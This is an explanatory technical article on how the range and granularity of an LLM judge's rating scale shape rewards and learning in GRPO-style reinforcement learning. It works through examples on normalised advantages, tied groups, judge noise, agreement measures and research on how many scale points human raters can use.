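# Rating scale range and granularity in language-model reward judgments

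## How a judge's score becomes a reward

In reinforcement learning, the model being trained, called the policy, attempts a task and receives a number, the reward, based on how well it did. An update to the model's parameters then makes highly rewarded behaviour more likely. For a maths problem with a known answer, a short program can assign a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. No such program can check whether a medical answer is sound or a negotiator was suitably firm. For tasks like these, developers can prompt another language model, the judge, to grade the attempt, and use the grade as the reward.

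Whoever sets up the judge has to choose whether it grades with pass or fail, a number from 1 to 5, 1 to 10 or 0 to 100, or one of several levels described in words. The choice can affect how closely the judge's grades match those of people, how often different attempts receive the same grade, and what the policy can learn.

Kwon, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Design with Language Models*, used GPT-3 as the source of reward to train small agents on bargaining and negotiation games. Their prompt described the task, the user's objective and the agent's behaviour, then asked whether that behaviour met the objective. A small parser turned the answer into a reward of 0 or 1. The 1–10 grade used in training came from evaluation. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, had models such as GPT-4 rate a chatbot's answer from 1 to 10 in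 a fixed format that a program could read. They wanted a cheap substitute for human ratings. They warned that single scores might miss subtle differences between two answers, but the format was still adopted for training.

### One task, four attempts

Suppose a user asks an agent to find the cheapest direct train from Leeds to London tomorrow morning and put it in the calendar. The agent makes four attempts:

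- Attempt A finds a train for the wrong day.
- Attempt B finds the right train but never opens the calendar.
- Attempt C finds the right train and enters it, with the arrival time ten minutes out.
- Attempt D gets everything right.

A judge grades each attempt, and a line of arithmetic maps the grade to a reward between 0 and 1:

reward = (score − lowest allowed score) / (highest allowed score − lowest allowed score)

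The table gives illustrative grades in five formats, with the reward in brackets. The labelled levels are 0 = "nothing the user can use", 1 = "part of the task done", 2 = "done, with a minor error" and 3 = "fully correct".

| Attempt | Pass/fail | 1–5 | 1–10 | 0–100 | Labelled level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | fail (0) | 2 (0.25) | 3 (0.22) | 25 (0.25) | 0 (0) |
| B | fail (0) | 3 (0.50) | 5 (0.44) | 50 (0.50) | 1 (0.33) |
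| C | pass (1) | 4 (0.75) | 8 (0.78) | 85 (0.85) | 2 (0.67) |
| D | pass (1) | 5 (1) | 9 (0.89) | 95 (0.95) | 3 (1) |

Attempt C is the same in every column, but its reward ranges from 0.67 to 1. Part of that spread is arithmetic, because the second-best of four levels maps to 0.67 and the second-best of five maps to 0.75. The rest comes from the judge, which in this example gives the attempt 85, whereas converting 4 out of 5 directly would give 75.

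### From rewards to an update

A reward of 0.75 means little until there is something to compare it with. Older methods trained a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict how much reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) replaced that network with a simple average. Its method, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same task and gives each one a group-relative advantage:

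advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

The policy update makes attempts above the group average more likely and attempts below it less likely, as *COPO* (2025) describes. An attempt can be a single answer or a whole trajectory, meaning everything an agent did from instruction to finish. *SmartSnap* (2025) applies the same formula to trajectories when training agents to gather evidence that they have finished a task.

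On the 1–5 scale the four train-booking rewards average 0.625, with a standard deviation of 0.28. Attempt D's advantage is therefore (1 − 0.625) / 0.28, or about 1.34. The same sum for every attempt and format gives:

| Format | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass/fail | −1.00 | −1.00 | +1.00 | +1.00 |
| 1–5 | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |
| 1–10 | −1.36 | −0.52 | +0.73 | +1.15 |
| 0–100 | −1.39 | −0.49 | +0.76 | +1.12 |
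| Labelled level | −1.34 | −0.45 | +0.45 | +1.34 |

The rows for 1–5 and for labelled levels are identical, although they were computed from different rewards. Subtracting the mean cancels any constant added to all the rewards, and dividing by the standard deviation cancels any constant that multiplies them. So a judge whose 0–100 scores were its 0–10 scores times ten would train the same policy on either scale. Under this formula, the numbers at the two ends of a scale matter only if they change how the judge spaces the attempts or which attempts it ties, as pass/fail scoring does with C and D.

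That cancellation depends on the division. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (Bay and Yearick, 2026) compares GRPO with Dr. GRPO, a variant that keeps the subtraction but drops the division. With this variant, the mapping step sets the size of the update. Attempt C's advantage would be 0.125 on the 1–5 scale and 0.167 on the labelled levels. On a 0–100 scale not mapped to [0,1], it would be 21.25, a hundred times its mapped value of about 0.21.

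Pass/fail rewards make the formula simple. Bay and Yearick describe a model that tries one maths problem eight times. If two of the eight attempts pass, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each success has an advantage of +1.73 and each failure has an advantage of −0.58. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every advantage is zero.

In one training run from *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025), the model being trained, Qwen2.5-7B, wrote 16 responses to each medical or scientific prompt. GPT-4o-mini graded each response from 1 to 10. The researchers rescaled the grades to [0,1] and used them as rewards in GRPO, the algorithm that updated the model.

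### Range, granularity and effective resolution

The range of a scale is its lowest and highest allowed scores, and its granularity is the number of distinct scores it allows. When a scale uses every whole number in its range, a wider range means more scores, so the two are easy to confuse. Allowing decimals adds scores without changing the range. A 0–5 scale has six scores in whole numbers, 51 with one decimal place and 501 with two, which is nearly five times the 101 whole-number scores on a 0–100 scale.

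Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied the effect of range by itself in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*. Human and machine raters scored the same items on 0–5, 0–10 and 0–100 scales. They could give fractions on all three, so no scale was short of available scores. However, a judge that is allowed to use fractions might still not use them.

Effective resolution is the number of quality levels that a judge reliably separates. If a judge on a 0–100 scale only ever writes 80, 85, 90 and 95, the granularity is 101 but the effective resolution is at most four, no better than the labelled levels in the train example. The effective resolution is even lower if grading the same attempt again often changes the score by five points, because the judge then doesn't reliably separate 85 from 90. Measuring effective resolution requires grading the same outputs repeatedly, or grading outputs whose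 quality is already known, because it can't be determined from the prompt.

Several yes/no answers can combine into a fine-grained reward. In another arm of their study, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge a checklist for each prompt, asked for a yes or no on every item, and divided the total weight of the satisfied items by the total weight of all items. An "essential" item weighed 1.0, an "important" one 0.7 and an "optional" one 0.3. With one item of each kind, a response that satisfies the essential and optional items earns 1.3 / 2.0 = 0.65. The eight possible combinations of answers give seven different rewards, because satisfying only the essential item earns 0.5, and so does satisfying only the other two.

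A single grade can also be read as either a hard score or a soft score. A language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next piece of text, so a judge that writes "4" has also assigned probabilities to the other allowed scores. Suppose a judge on the 1–5 scale gives probability 0.2 to a score of 3, 0.5 to 4 and 0.3 to 5. The hard score is the score the judge writes, or its most probable one, which here is 4. The soft score is the probability-weighted average of the allowed scores, which here is 0.2 × 3 + 0.5 × 4 + 0.3 × 5 = 4.1.

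### Measuring agreement with people

Researchers usually test a judge by comparing its grades with human ones, using several measures that can lead to opposite conclusions about the same data. For example, suppose the judge grades attempts A to D as 3, 5, 8 and 9 on a 1–10 scale, and two people grade the same attempts. Ana is strict and gives 1, 3, 6 and 7, always two points below the judge. Ben gives 3, 5, 9 and 8, matching the judge on A and B but preferring C to D.

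**Rank agreement** depends only on order. Spearman's correlation replaces each score with its rank and correlates the ranks. Ana ranks the attempts in the same order as the judge, so her correlation is 1. Ben swaps the top two, so his is 0.80. Kendall's correlation compares the order within each pair of attempts. Four attempts make six pairs. Ben and the judge order five of them the same way and one the opposite way, so his correlation is (5 − 1) / 6 = 0.67.

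**Mean absolute error divided by the range** measures only the distance between scores. Ana differs from the judge by 2 points on every attempt, on a scale 9 points long, which gives an error of 0.22. Ben differs by half a point on average, which gives 0.06. Dividing by the range makes errors comparable between scales of different lengths.

**The intraclass correlation coefficient**, or ICC, is a share of variance. As Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, explain it, the numerator is the variance of interest, here the real differences between attempts. The denominator is the total variance. In the absolute-agreement version, the total includes systematic offsets between raters as well as random noise:

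ICC = variance between attempts / (variance between attempts + variance from rater offsets + noise variance)

For Ana and the judge, the three estimates are 7.58, 2.00 and 0, so the ICC is 7.58 / 9.58 = 0.79. Another version, the consistency ICC, leaves the offset of 2.00 out of the denominator and equals 1. Liljequist and colleagues treat such a gap between the two versions as a sign that one rater scores systematically higher than another.

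**Krippendorff's alpha** is 1 minus the ratio of the disagreement observed to the disagreement expected by chance. For numerical scores, disagreement means squared difference. Ana and the judge differ by 2 on each attempt, a squared difference of 4, while two scores drawn at random from all eight differ by 15.3 on average when squared. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4 / 15.3 = 0.74. It works with any number of raters and with missing scores, which makes it convenient for checking the consistency of a panel of judges, or of one judge over repeated gradings. Its weakness, according to *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies*, is that it does not distinguish systematic bias from random error. (So "consistency" has a stricter sense here than in the consistency ICC, which forgives a constant offset.)

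| Measure | Judge and Ana | Judge and Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Spearman | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Kendall | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Error / range (lower is better) | 0.22 | 0.06 |
| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.79 | 0.97 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.74 | 0.96 |

The judge agrees better with Ben by the last three measures, but better with Ana for training by group-relative advantage. Her two-point offset disappears when the formula subtracts the mean, so her grades and the judge's would produce the same update. Ben's grades would wrongly push the policy towards C over D.

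The offset matters again once there is a cut-off. *Inter-rater agreement in trait judgements from faces* explains that, for ratings of photographs, consistent ordering is enough to pick out the highest- and lowest-rated faces, but selecting faces above a fixed score requires absolute agreement. If a developer turns the 1–10 grades into pass/fail rewards with a pass mark of 7, Ana passes only D while the judge passes C and D.

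ICC also depends on how varied the graded items are. Suppose human raters give four good attempts 8, 8, 9 and 9, and the judge gives them 8, 9, 8 and 9. The average error is half a point, as it was with Ben, but the ICC falls from 0.97 to 0, and so do both rank correlations. Li and colleagues report both ICC and range-normalised error because the error can stay small while the judge misses the differences between items. A benchmark mixes terrible answers with excellent ones, whereas one policy's attempts at one task may well be close in quality. In that case, a high ICC on the benchmark is weak evidence that the judge can rank those attempts correctly.

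## What coarse, saturated and noisy scores do to learning

### What grouping throws away

A scale with few levels gives the same score to attempts of different quality. In *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, Max (1960) calculated the resulting loss for electrical signals, and the same arithmetic applies to grades. If a judge sorts attempts into levels without error, the scores keep the variance in quality between levels but lose the variance within them. For a normal distribution, Max calculated the cut points that minimize this loss, and the smallest loss possible when the levels must be evenly spaced.

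| Number of levels | Variance kept, ideal cut points | Variance kept, evenly spaced levels |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 64% | 64% |
| 3 | 81% | 81% |
| 4 | 88% | 88% |
| 5 | 92% | 92% |
| 10 | 98% | 97% |
| 36 | 99.8% | 99.7% |

Cox studied the same loss for statistical grouping in 1957, according to *A note on optimum grouping and the relative discriminating power* (Hung and Kshirsagar, 1984). Most of the gain from adding levels comes from the first few. Spacing the levels evenly loses almost nothing, which is convenient because judges usually write whole numbers.

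The figures depend on where the cut points fall. For five levels, the ideal cuts are 0.38 and 1.24 standard deviations on either side of the average, so the levels hold about 11%, 24%, 30%, 24% and 11% of attempts. A pass mark at the average keeps 64% of the variance, but this drops to 34% if 90% of attempts pass and 7% if 99% pass. If 60% of attempts score 5, 35% score 4 and 5% score 3, a five-point scale keeps about 69%, only slightly more than the pass mark at the average.

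A scale can also suit a benchmark but be too coarse for one policy. If the ideal five-level scale for a wide range of answers is used to score one policy's attempts at one task, and those attempts vary only a quarter as much around the middle of the scale, about 87% of them get a 3.

Judges also make errors, which makes extra levels less useful. Suppose a judge's unrounded score shares half its variance with true quality, and both follow normal distributions. Rounding to five well-placed levels reduces the shared variance to 46%, and rounding to ten reduces it to 49%. Using ten levels instead of five therefore recovers about three percentage points, compared with the fifty lost to the judge's errors.

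Reducing the judge's probabilities to a single score also loses information. In *TrustJudge*, Wang, Song and colleagues (2025) prove that two answers can get the same hard score even when the judge's probabilities for them differ. For example, suppose the judge puts probability 0.6 on a score of 4 and 0.4 on 5 for one answer, and 0.9 on 4 and 0.1 on 3 for another. It gives both answers a 4, although their soft scores (the probability-weighted averages) are 4.4 and 3.9.

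### Ties and ceilings

A group in which every attempt gets the same score gives the policy nothing to learn from. With pass/fail scoring, the chance of such a tie follows from the pass rate p and the number of attempts G. All G attempts pass with probability p^G and all fail with probability (1 − p)^G, assuming the attempts are independent, so:

probability of a tied group = p^G + (1 − p)^G

For a pass rate of 0.9 and eight attempts, this probability is 0.43. *Where Groups Split* (Ellison, Ruiz and colleagues, 2026) proves that the probability is lowest at a pass rate of one half and always falls as the group grows. The table gives some values. A pass rate of 0.1 gives the same results as 0.9, and 0.01 the same as 0.99.

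| Pass rate | 4 attempts | 8 attempts | 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12.5% | 0.8% | under 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 41% | 17% | 3% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 43% | 19% |
| 0.99 | 96% | 92% | 85% |

Putting a policy's average pass rate into the formula underestimates how often groups tie. If half the tasks have a pass rate of 0.1 and half 0.9, the average is 0.5, which gives a tie rate of under 1% for groups of eight attempts, but the true rate is 43%. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) proves that this error is always an underestimate, and reports ties in 69% of 800 logged groups of four attempts.

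Ties are common in training with right/wrong rewards. In a GRPO run on mathematics problems with eight attempts per group, *EP-GRPO* (2026) found tied groups at 59% of training steps, with the share rising from 54% early on to 62% late. *PAPO* (2026) reports that the share of attempts with zero advantage rose from about 40% to 69% as a model improved, and that accuracy levelled off at the same time.

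A graded scale produces fewer ties than pass/fail scoring only if the judge spreads its scores across the scale. If a policy's attempts receive score s with probability q(s), the chance that all G scores in a group match is the sum of q(s)^G over every score. With ten equally likely scores, the chance that eight attempts all tie is one in ten million. But if 90% of attempts score 95 on a 0–100 scale, at least 43% of groups of eight tie, as they would under pass/fail scoring with a pass rate of 0.9.

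Attempts can also tie within a group whose scores aren't all the same. Suppose a judge on a 1–10 scale gives 9 to 70% of attempts, 8 to 20% and 10 to 10%. All eight scores match in 6% of eight-attempt groups, but 54% of pairs of attempts tie. If seven attempts score 9 and one scores 8, the 8 gets an advantage of −2.65 and each 9 gets +0.38. The policy learns to avoid whatever earned the 8, but gets no information about which of the other seven was best.

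Graded scores allow learning even on tasks where every attempt fails. If four attempts score 1, 1, 1 and 3 out of 10, pass/fail scoring would give all four the same score, while graded scoring gives the 3 an advantage of +1.73. *CoRPO* (2025) argues that a failed attempt should never receive a positive advantage merely for beating a poor average. This objection is strong when the 3 reflects a judge's poorly calibrated partial credit on a question with one right answer, but weaker for the train-booking agent, which makes real progress by finding the right train even if it doesn't open the calendar.

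#### Discarding tied groups

*DAPO* (2025), a training method from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, handles ties through "dynamic sampling". It generates extra groups, discards those in which every answer is right or every answer is wrong, and continues until the batch is full. Adding this step, the last of five changes, raised a 32-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, from 42 to 50. Filtering requires more samples, but the run reached the same performance sooner because it took fewer training steps.

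Later results are less encouraging. Ellison and colleagues measured gains of less than one percentage point on mathematics in two small models. *Comparative Analysis and Parametric Tuning of PPO, GRPO, and DAPO* (2025) found that dynamic sampling limited accuracy after it peaked around step 75 and required more computation.

*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) points out that the filter recovers no training signal from the tasks it drops. Attempts at very hard or very easy tasks nearly always receive tied scores, so training concentrates on tasks of medium difficulty. The paper proposes instead sampling more attempts at the harder tasks until one succeeds.

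On hard tasks, the filter also strengthens punishment relative to reward. A wrong answer to a hard question usually sits in an all-wrong group, where its advantage is zero. Discarding those groups makes the average advantage of the remaining wrong answers much more negative. It barely changes the average for right answers, which are rare and almost never in tied groups. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) derives this imbalance and argues that it does more to steer the model away from wrong answers it has seen than to reinforce right ones.

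Adding an artificial failure to an all-pass group doesn't solve the problem either. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) calculates that each extra zero raises the advantage of every passing attempt, but observes that larger advantages do not improve performance. The advantages all rise by the same amount, so the zeros don't help distinguish better passing attempts from worse ones.

For judge scores between 0 and 1, *Failure Makes the Agent Stronger* (2025) replaces the all-or-nothing test with a required minimum variance in each group's scores. Noisy scores rarely tie, so a group scored 86, 86, 86 and 87 would pass a filter like DAPO's, though the one-point difference may be noise.

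### When the range still matters

*Group Entropy-Controlled Policy Optimization* (2026) notes that rewards of −1 and +1 are equivalent to rewards of 0 and 1, because group normalisation cancels any linear change of range.

Without the division, as in Dr. GRPO, the reward range affects the size of the update. Even with rewards fixed at 0 and 1, removing the division shrinks advantages by a factor of two to three for groups of eight, and *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports a factor of up to ten for groups of 64 to 128. Comparing the two methods at the same learning rate therefore also changes the step size. Adam, a common optimiser, rescales each update by the recent size of the gradients, which cancels much of a uniform change but can't restore the balance between groups.

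Range also matters when a fixed penalty discourages the policy from drifting from its starting model. Let λ be the weight on the usual penalty, the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models. If training maximises average reward minus this weighted penalty, the best policy multiplies the starting model's odds of one output over another by exp(reward difference / λ). With λ = 0.1 and rewards between 0 and 1, a difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds by 2.7. If the developer forgets to convert a 0–10 score, the same difference becomes 1 and multiplies the odds by about 22,000. GRPO avoids this problem because its objective, as *DAPO* sets it out, applies the penalty outside the normalised advantage, so the range cancels before the penalty is applied. DAPO itself has no such penalty.

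When a developer adds several rewards together, normalising the total does not correct for differences in their ranges. Suppose a judge scores answers from 0 to 100 and a program adds 1 point for correct formatting. A correctly formatted answer that the judge scores 80 gets a total of 81, and ranks below a badly formatted answer that the judge scores 84. If the developer first converts the judge's scores to the range 0 to 1, the totals are 1.80 and 0.84, and the correctly formatted answer ranks higher.

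*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025) compares two ways to combine a quality reward with a diversity reward. One normalises each reward before adding them. The other multiplies them, so rescaling either reward changes every total by the same factor. Multiplying did better on one benchmark and about the same on the others.

A small bonus can dominate the update when the main reward is tied. If every attempt fails, only the bonus varies, and dividing by its standard deviation makes it the whole advantage. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) analyses this for agents that earn a small extra reward for predicting what they will observe next.

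### Noise in nearly tied groups

Four attempts with scores of 86, 86, 86 and 87 have a mean of 86.25 and a standard deviation of 0.43, so their normalized advantages are −0.58, −0.58, −0.58 and +1.73. Pass/fail scores of 0, 0, 0 and 1 give the same advantages. If the extra point was noise, training still reinforces that attempt as strongly as it would the only success in four.

When a group has two attempts, GRPO's division by the standard deviation leaves only the sign of the difference between their scores (*When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament*, 2026), so scores of 86 and 87 produce the same update as scores of 0 and 100.

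Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Pref-GRPO*, studied image generators trained on scores from reward models and found that similar images from one prompt often received nearly identical scores. The size of the update is inversely proportional to the standard deviation of a prompt's scores, so tiny differences in score had large effects, and the generators drifted towards oversaturated or unnaturally dark images. They call this an "illusory advantage". Their alternative scores each image by the share of head-to-head comparisons it wins. This spreads the rewards out, but if the images are equally good and the comparisons are nearly random, the spread is also noise.

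*Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* models each score as true quality plus random noise, so the variance of the scores is roughly the sum of the variances of quality and noise. Suppose a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points on a 0–100 scale. Early in training, the attempts' true quality may have a standard deviation of 10 points, so 96% of the variance in scores comes from quality. Later, when the attempts have become similar and the standard deviation of quality is 1 point, only 20% does. Dividing by the standard deviation of each group's scores gives both groups advantages of the same size.

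*Multi-Stakeholder LLM Alignment* (2026) derives how often noise reverses an update. Let SNR, the signal-to-noise ratio, be the variance of true quality divided by the variance of the noise. For an attempt one standard deviation better than its group, the chance of a positive advantage is:

Φ(√SNR / √(1 − 1/G))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In the early group the SNR is 25 and the sign is almost always right. In the later group it is 0.25, and with eight attempts the sign is right about 70% of the time. Most attempts lie closer to the average and do worse. *Learning to Present* (2026) treats an SNR of 1 as the point below which noise dominates, but nothing abrupt happens there: the formula gives 86% at that point.

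#### Fine scales and small differences

Granularity affects how much dividing by the group's standard deviation can inflate a small difference in reward. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (2026) shows that with 0/1 rewards and eight attempts, this divisor varies by a factor of at most 1.51 among groups whose rewards are not all equal. It is 0.33 when one attempt differs from the rest and 0.50 when they split evenly. With rewards in steps of 1/n, a difference of one step can receive the same advantage as a difference spanning the whole range, so the smaller difference is amplified n-fold. That factor is 100 for whole-number scores from 0 to 100 and 4 for scores from 1 to 5.

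A coarse scale can therefore protect a policy from noise by tying attempts that a fine scale would separate at random, but it enlarges small errors for the few attempts near a boundary between bands. If a judge's noise has a standard deviation of 2 points, its scores for two equally good attempts differ about 86% of the time on a whole-number 0–100 scale. If the judge instead rounds to five bands, the two attempts nearly always tie when both sit in the middle of a band. When both sit on a boundary, their scores differ half the time, and by a full step.

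The amplification is a worst case. In *Many Right Answers, One Training Example*, the reward was the share of up to 40 people who had named an item in a recommended list. One 3-billion-parameter model diverged when trained with these fractional rewards and per-group division, but a 2-billion-parameter model trained normally once the researchers controlled its output length.

#### Dropping the division

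Without the division, a nearly tied group produces a small update. In the example with 2 points of noise, the later group's typical advantage would be 4.6 times smaller than the early group's. The later group's scores are still 80% noise, but they have less influence on the policy.

Still, one reason to keep the division is that it makes advantages comparable between prompts whose rewards have different ranges, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. If a judge scores maths answers from 10 to 100 but essays only from 70 to 80, then without the division the maths answers would have most of the influence on training.

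The division also changes the weight of easy and hard tasks, which *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) calls a difficulty bias. For pass/fail rewards, Bay and Yearick prove that the size of a GRPO update is still proportional to the group's standard deviation after the division. Without the division, it is proportional to the variance. A group with one success in eight therefore gets 66% of the weight of an evenly split group under GRPO, and 44% without the division.

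Experiments are consistent with the idea that whether the division does harm depends on noise in the scores. *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* reports that dropping the division raised a model's win rate on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of chat answers, from 48.7% to 52.6% when the scores came from a reward model trained on human preferences. Dropping it made little difference with 0/1 rewards for mathematics. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) also used 0/1 rewards, in short runs of a one-billion-parameter model, and found that the gain from dropping the division was no larger than the variation between random seeds.

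A compromise is to divide by the standard deviation of the whole batch, so that one nearly tied group has little effect on the divisor. *Many Right Answers, One Training Example* reports steady improvement with this method, although per-group division did better on the 2-billion-parameter model.

### Unequal steps

Reinforcement learning maximises average reward, and averages depend on the distances between scores as well as their order. Suppose one policy always scores 6 and another scores 9 or 2 with equal chance. Their averages are 6 and 5.5, so training favours the steady policy. Squaring every score keeps all outputs in the same order, but the averages become 36 and 42.5, so training now favours the erratic policy.

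Group normalisation does not remove this dependence. Scores of 2, 6, 6 and 9 have advantages of −1.51, +0.10, +0.10 and +1.31. Squaring the scores before normalising changes the advantages to −1.29, −0.12, −0.12 and +1.52, so the two attempts that scored 6 go from slightly encouraged to slightly discouraged.

So a judge can match people's rankings perfectly and still train a different policy than their scores would have. The spacing between scores also matters for labelled levels. Assigning 0, 1, 2 and 3 to the four train-booking levels makes the step from "nothing the user can use" to "part of the task done" worth as much as the step from "a minor error" to "fully correct". A developer who doesn't value those steps equally has to choose different numbers.

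Some other uses of a judge require only that it rank outputs correctly. In best-of-N sampling, a model produces several answers and returns the one the judge scores highest. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) prove in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* that a judge that ranks every output correctly is optimal for this, whatever the gaps between its scores.

### Reward variance and the speed of learning

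Razin and colleagues' main result concerns training, where the gaps between scores do matter. They define a reward model's accuracy as the share of output pairs it orders correctly, and reward variance as the variance of its scores over outputs the policy is likely to produce for one prompt. Reward variance equals half the average squared difference between two sampled outputs' scores, so it measures the size of the gaps, which accuracy ignores.

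Their theorem gives a minimum time for the policy's average reward to rise by a chosen amount:

time ≥ constant × (average reward variance of the starting policy)^(−1/3)

Cutting the variance to an eighth doubles this minimum. The result holds for progress in both training reward and true quality, so learning from even a perfectly accurate judge can be slow if it gives likely outputs nearly equal scores. Low variance guarantees slow learning, but learning can also be slow when variance is high.

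The proof starts from the fact that a language model computes a number for each possible next piece of text and converts these numbers to probabilities with the softmax function. For such a model, the gradient of average reward is small when reward variance is small. Razin and colleagues show that the higher derivatives shrink as well, so the gradient can't grow quickly during training.

The theorem has several assumptions:

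- Rewards lie in a bounded interval, here −1 to 1.
- Training follows the exact gradient in infinitesimally small steps, whereas real training estimates the gradient from a few samples.
- The constant depends on the length of the outputs, the weight of the drift penalty, and how sensitive the network's outputs are to its parameters. If that sensitivity grew a great deal during training, it could offset low variance.

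Two further theorems assume a "tabular" policy, which has a separate adjustable number for every possible output. One shows that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that is nearly always wrong. The other shows that the best reward model can depend on the policy being trained. On a rating scale, a judge may therefore separate a weak model's attempts well but give a strong model's attempts nearly the same score.

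A wider range is not useful in itself. Multiplying every reward by c multiplies the variance by c², so Razin and colleagues put all their reward models on a common scale before comparing them. The theorem also concerns average reward without GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation. When a group's scores are compressed but free of noise, this division restores the size of the update. With a noisy judge, it also enlarges the noise, so compression can make learning less accurate rather than slower.

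In their main experiment, Razin and colleagues trained a 2.8-billion-parameter policy on several rewards, using a strong reward model as a stand-in for true quality. One reward ranked every output as the strong model did but squeezed the scores together. Its variance was 0.11, against 0.31 to 0.63 for rewards that ordered only 59% to 66% of the policy's own output pairs correctly, and the policy improved markedly more slowly with it. Across the rewards, variance had a correlation of 0.83 with the gain in true quality after one pass through the data, and the average of variance and accuracy had a correlation of 0.94, though both figures are based on only a few rewards. The advantage of the inaccurate rewards was temporary, since with longer training true quality levelled off sooner under them and could fall.

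Variance from noise does not help learning. The theorem assumes each output has a fixed reward. If a judge adds random error that averages to zero, each output's average score stays the same, and so does the exact gradient. *On Training in Imagination* (2026) shows that such noise leaves the estimated gradient of a basic policy-gradient method correct on average but makes it more variable, so the policy needs more samples to learn the same thing.

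A grader that passes each attempt with 50% probability, whether the attempt is good or bad, produces rewards with the highest variance that 0/1 scores can have, and few groups of eight attempts receive identical scores. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows that the learning signal is still zero. In its model, learning depends on the grader's true-pass rate minus its false-pass rate. When the difference is negative, the policy learns to prefer bad attempts.

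Unlike random noise, a consistent error, such as always favouring long answers, adds to the reward variance in the theorem and speeds up learning of the wrong behaviour. In a second experiment by Razin and colleagues, the reward model with the highest variance for every starting policy produced the largest rise in its own scores, but not the largest rise in true quality, because it was inaccurate.

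Grading the same attempts several times can show how much of the variance in scores is random noise. If scores of different attempts have a variance of 5, and repeated scores of a single attempt have a variance of 4, only about 1 comes from consistent differences in how the judge scores the attempts. Some of that may still be a repeatable bias, such as scoring longer attempts higher, and checking for this requires human ratings or attempts of known quality.

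## How many scale points human raters can use

Symonds proposed giving raters seven options in 1924 because that number gave the most reliable scores, as Preston and Colman (2000) recount in *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*. In 1956 the psychologist George Miller strengthened the case by arguing that people can tell apart only seven items, plus or minus two. Later studies mostly agree that two or three points are too few, but they agree much less on whether a scale can have too many.

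### Reliability from 2 points to 101

Preston and Colman asked 149 people, mostly students, to rate five aspects, such as cleanliness and promptness, of a shop or restaurant they had visited. Each person answered the same five questions on eleven scales, one for each length from 2 to 11 points and one from 0 to 100. People circled a number on the ten shorter scales, which had words only at the ends, and wrote in a number for the 0–100 scale. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the whole questionnaire.

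In the table, "retest" is the correlation between ratings on the two occasions. "Validity" is the correlation between a person's combined answers and a separate overall rating of the same place. The last two columns show people's average opinions of each scale, out of 100.

| Points | Retest | Validity | Easy to use | Lets me express my feelings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79 | 18 |
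| 3 | 0.86 | 0.82 | 81 | 40 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.85 | 82 | 52 |
| 5 | 0.91 | 0.87 | 84 | 64 |
| 7 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 82 | 69 |
| 9 | 0.94 | 0.89 | 81 | 73 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.87 | 83 | 76 |
| 101 | 0.90 | 0.89 | 74 | 79 |

In Preston and Colman's study, retest reliability was highest for scales with 8 and 9 points. Both were significantly more reliable than scales with 2, 3 or 4 points, and also more reliable than a 0–100 scale. Preston and Colman recommend 7, 9 or 10 points, but the differences in retest reliability among 5, 7 and 10 points were not statistically significant, and neither were any of the differences in validity.

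The overall rating was on a 0–100 scale, which may have favoured answers given on the same scale. Adding answers together helped the short scales, because five two-point answers have six possible totals, while a single pass/fail verdict has two possible values. Each person also chose which place to rate, so the data include both good and bad places, which makes high correlations easier to reach.

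In *Effect of the Number of Response Categories on the Reliability and Validity of Rating Scales*, Lozano, García-Cueto and Muñiz (2008) simulated answers to 30 related questions from samples of 50 to 500 respondents, with two to nine options per question. Reliability and validity rose with the number of options but hardly improved beyond seven, so they recommend four to seven. According to Preston and Colman, Cicchetti and colleagues had earlier simulated scales with up to 100 options and found neither a substantial gain nor a loss beyond seven.

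Lozano and colleagues also warn that offering more options than people can tell apart is likely to add new errors. Their simulation could not test this, because simulated respondents never get tired or confused. The simulation measures the loss from grouping, which was calculated for a single grade in the previous section.

Researchers disagree about whether long scales harm real ratings. Krosnick and Presser (2009), in *Question and Questionnaire Design*, reviewed decades of survey experiments and concluded that seven points are probably best in many cases. They ask what 76, 77 and 78 could mean on a 101-point scale, and suggest that very long scales reduce validity. Lewis and Sauro, in *Do Too Many Response Options Confuse People?*, say they know of no evidence that reliability falls as a scale gets longer. They blame confusion on vague labels, such as "fairly often" next to "often". Preston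 and Colman's drop in reliability from 0.94 to 0.90 is such evidence, although their 0–100 scale also had a different layout.

A 1939 experiment described by Krosnick and Presser supports using fine scales. Champney and Marshall had raters mark their answers on a 9-centimetre line, then divided the line into different numbers of equal bands. The correlation between two ratings of sociability rose from 0.56 with 2 bands to 0.70 with 9 and 0.74 with 18, then stayed between 0.75 and 0.77 with up to 90 bands. The raters' marks therefore contained more information than nine levels could record. But the raters never had to choose among 90 numbers, so the experiment doesn't show whether people can do that well.

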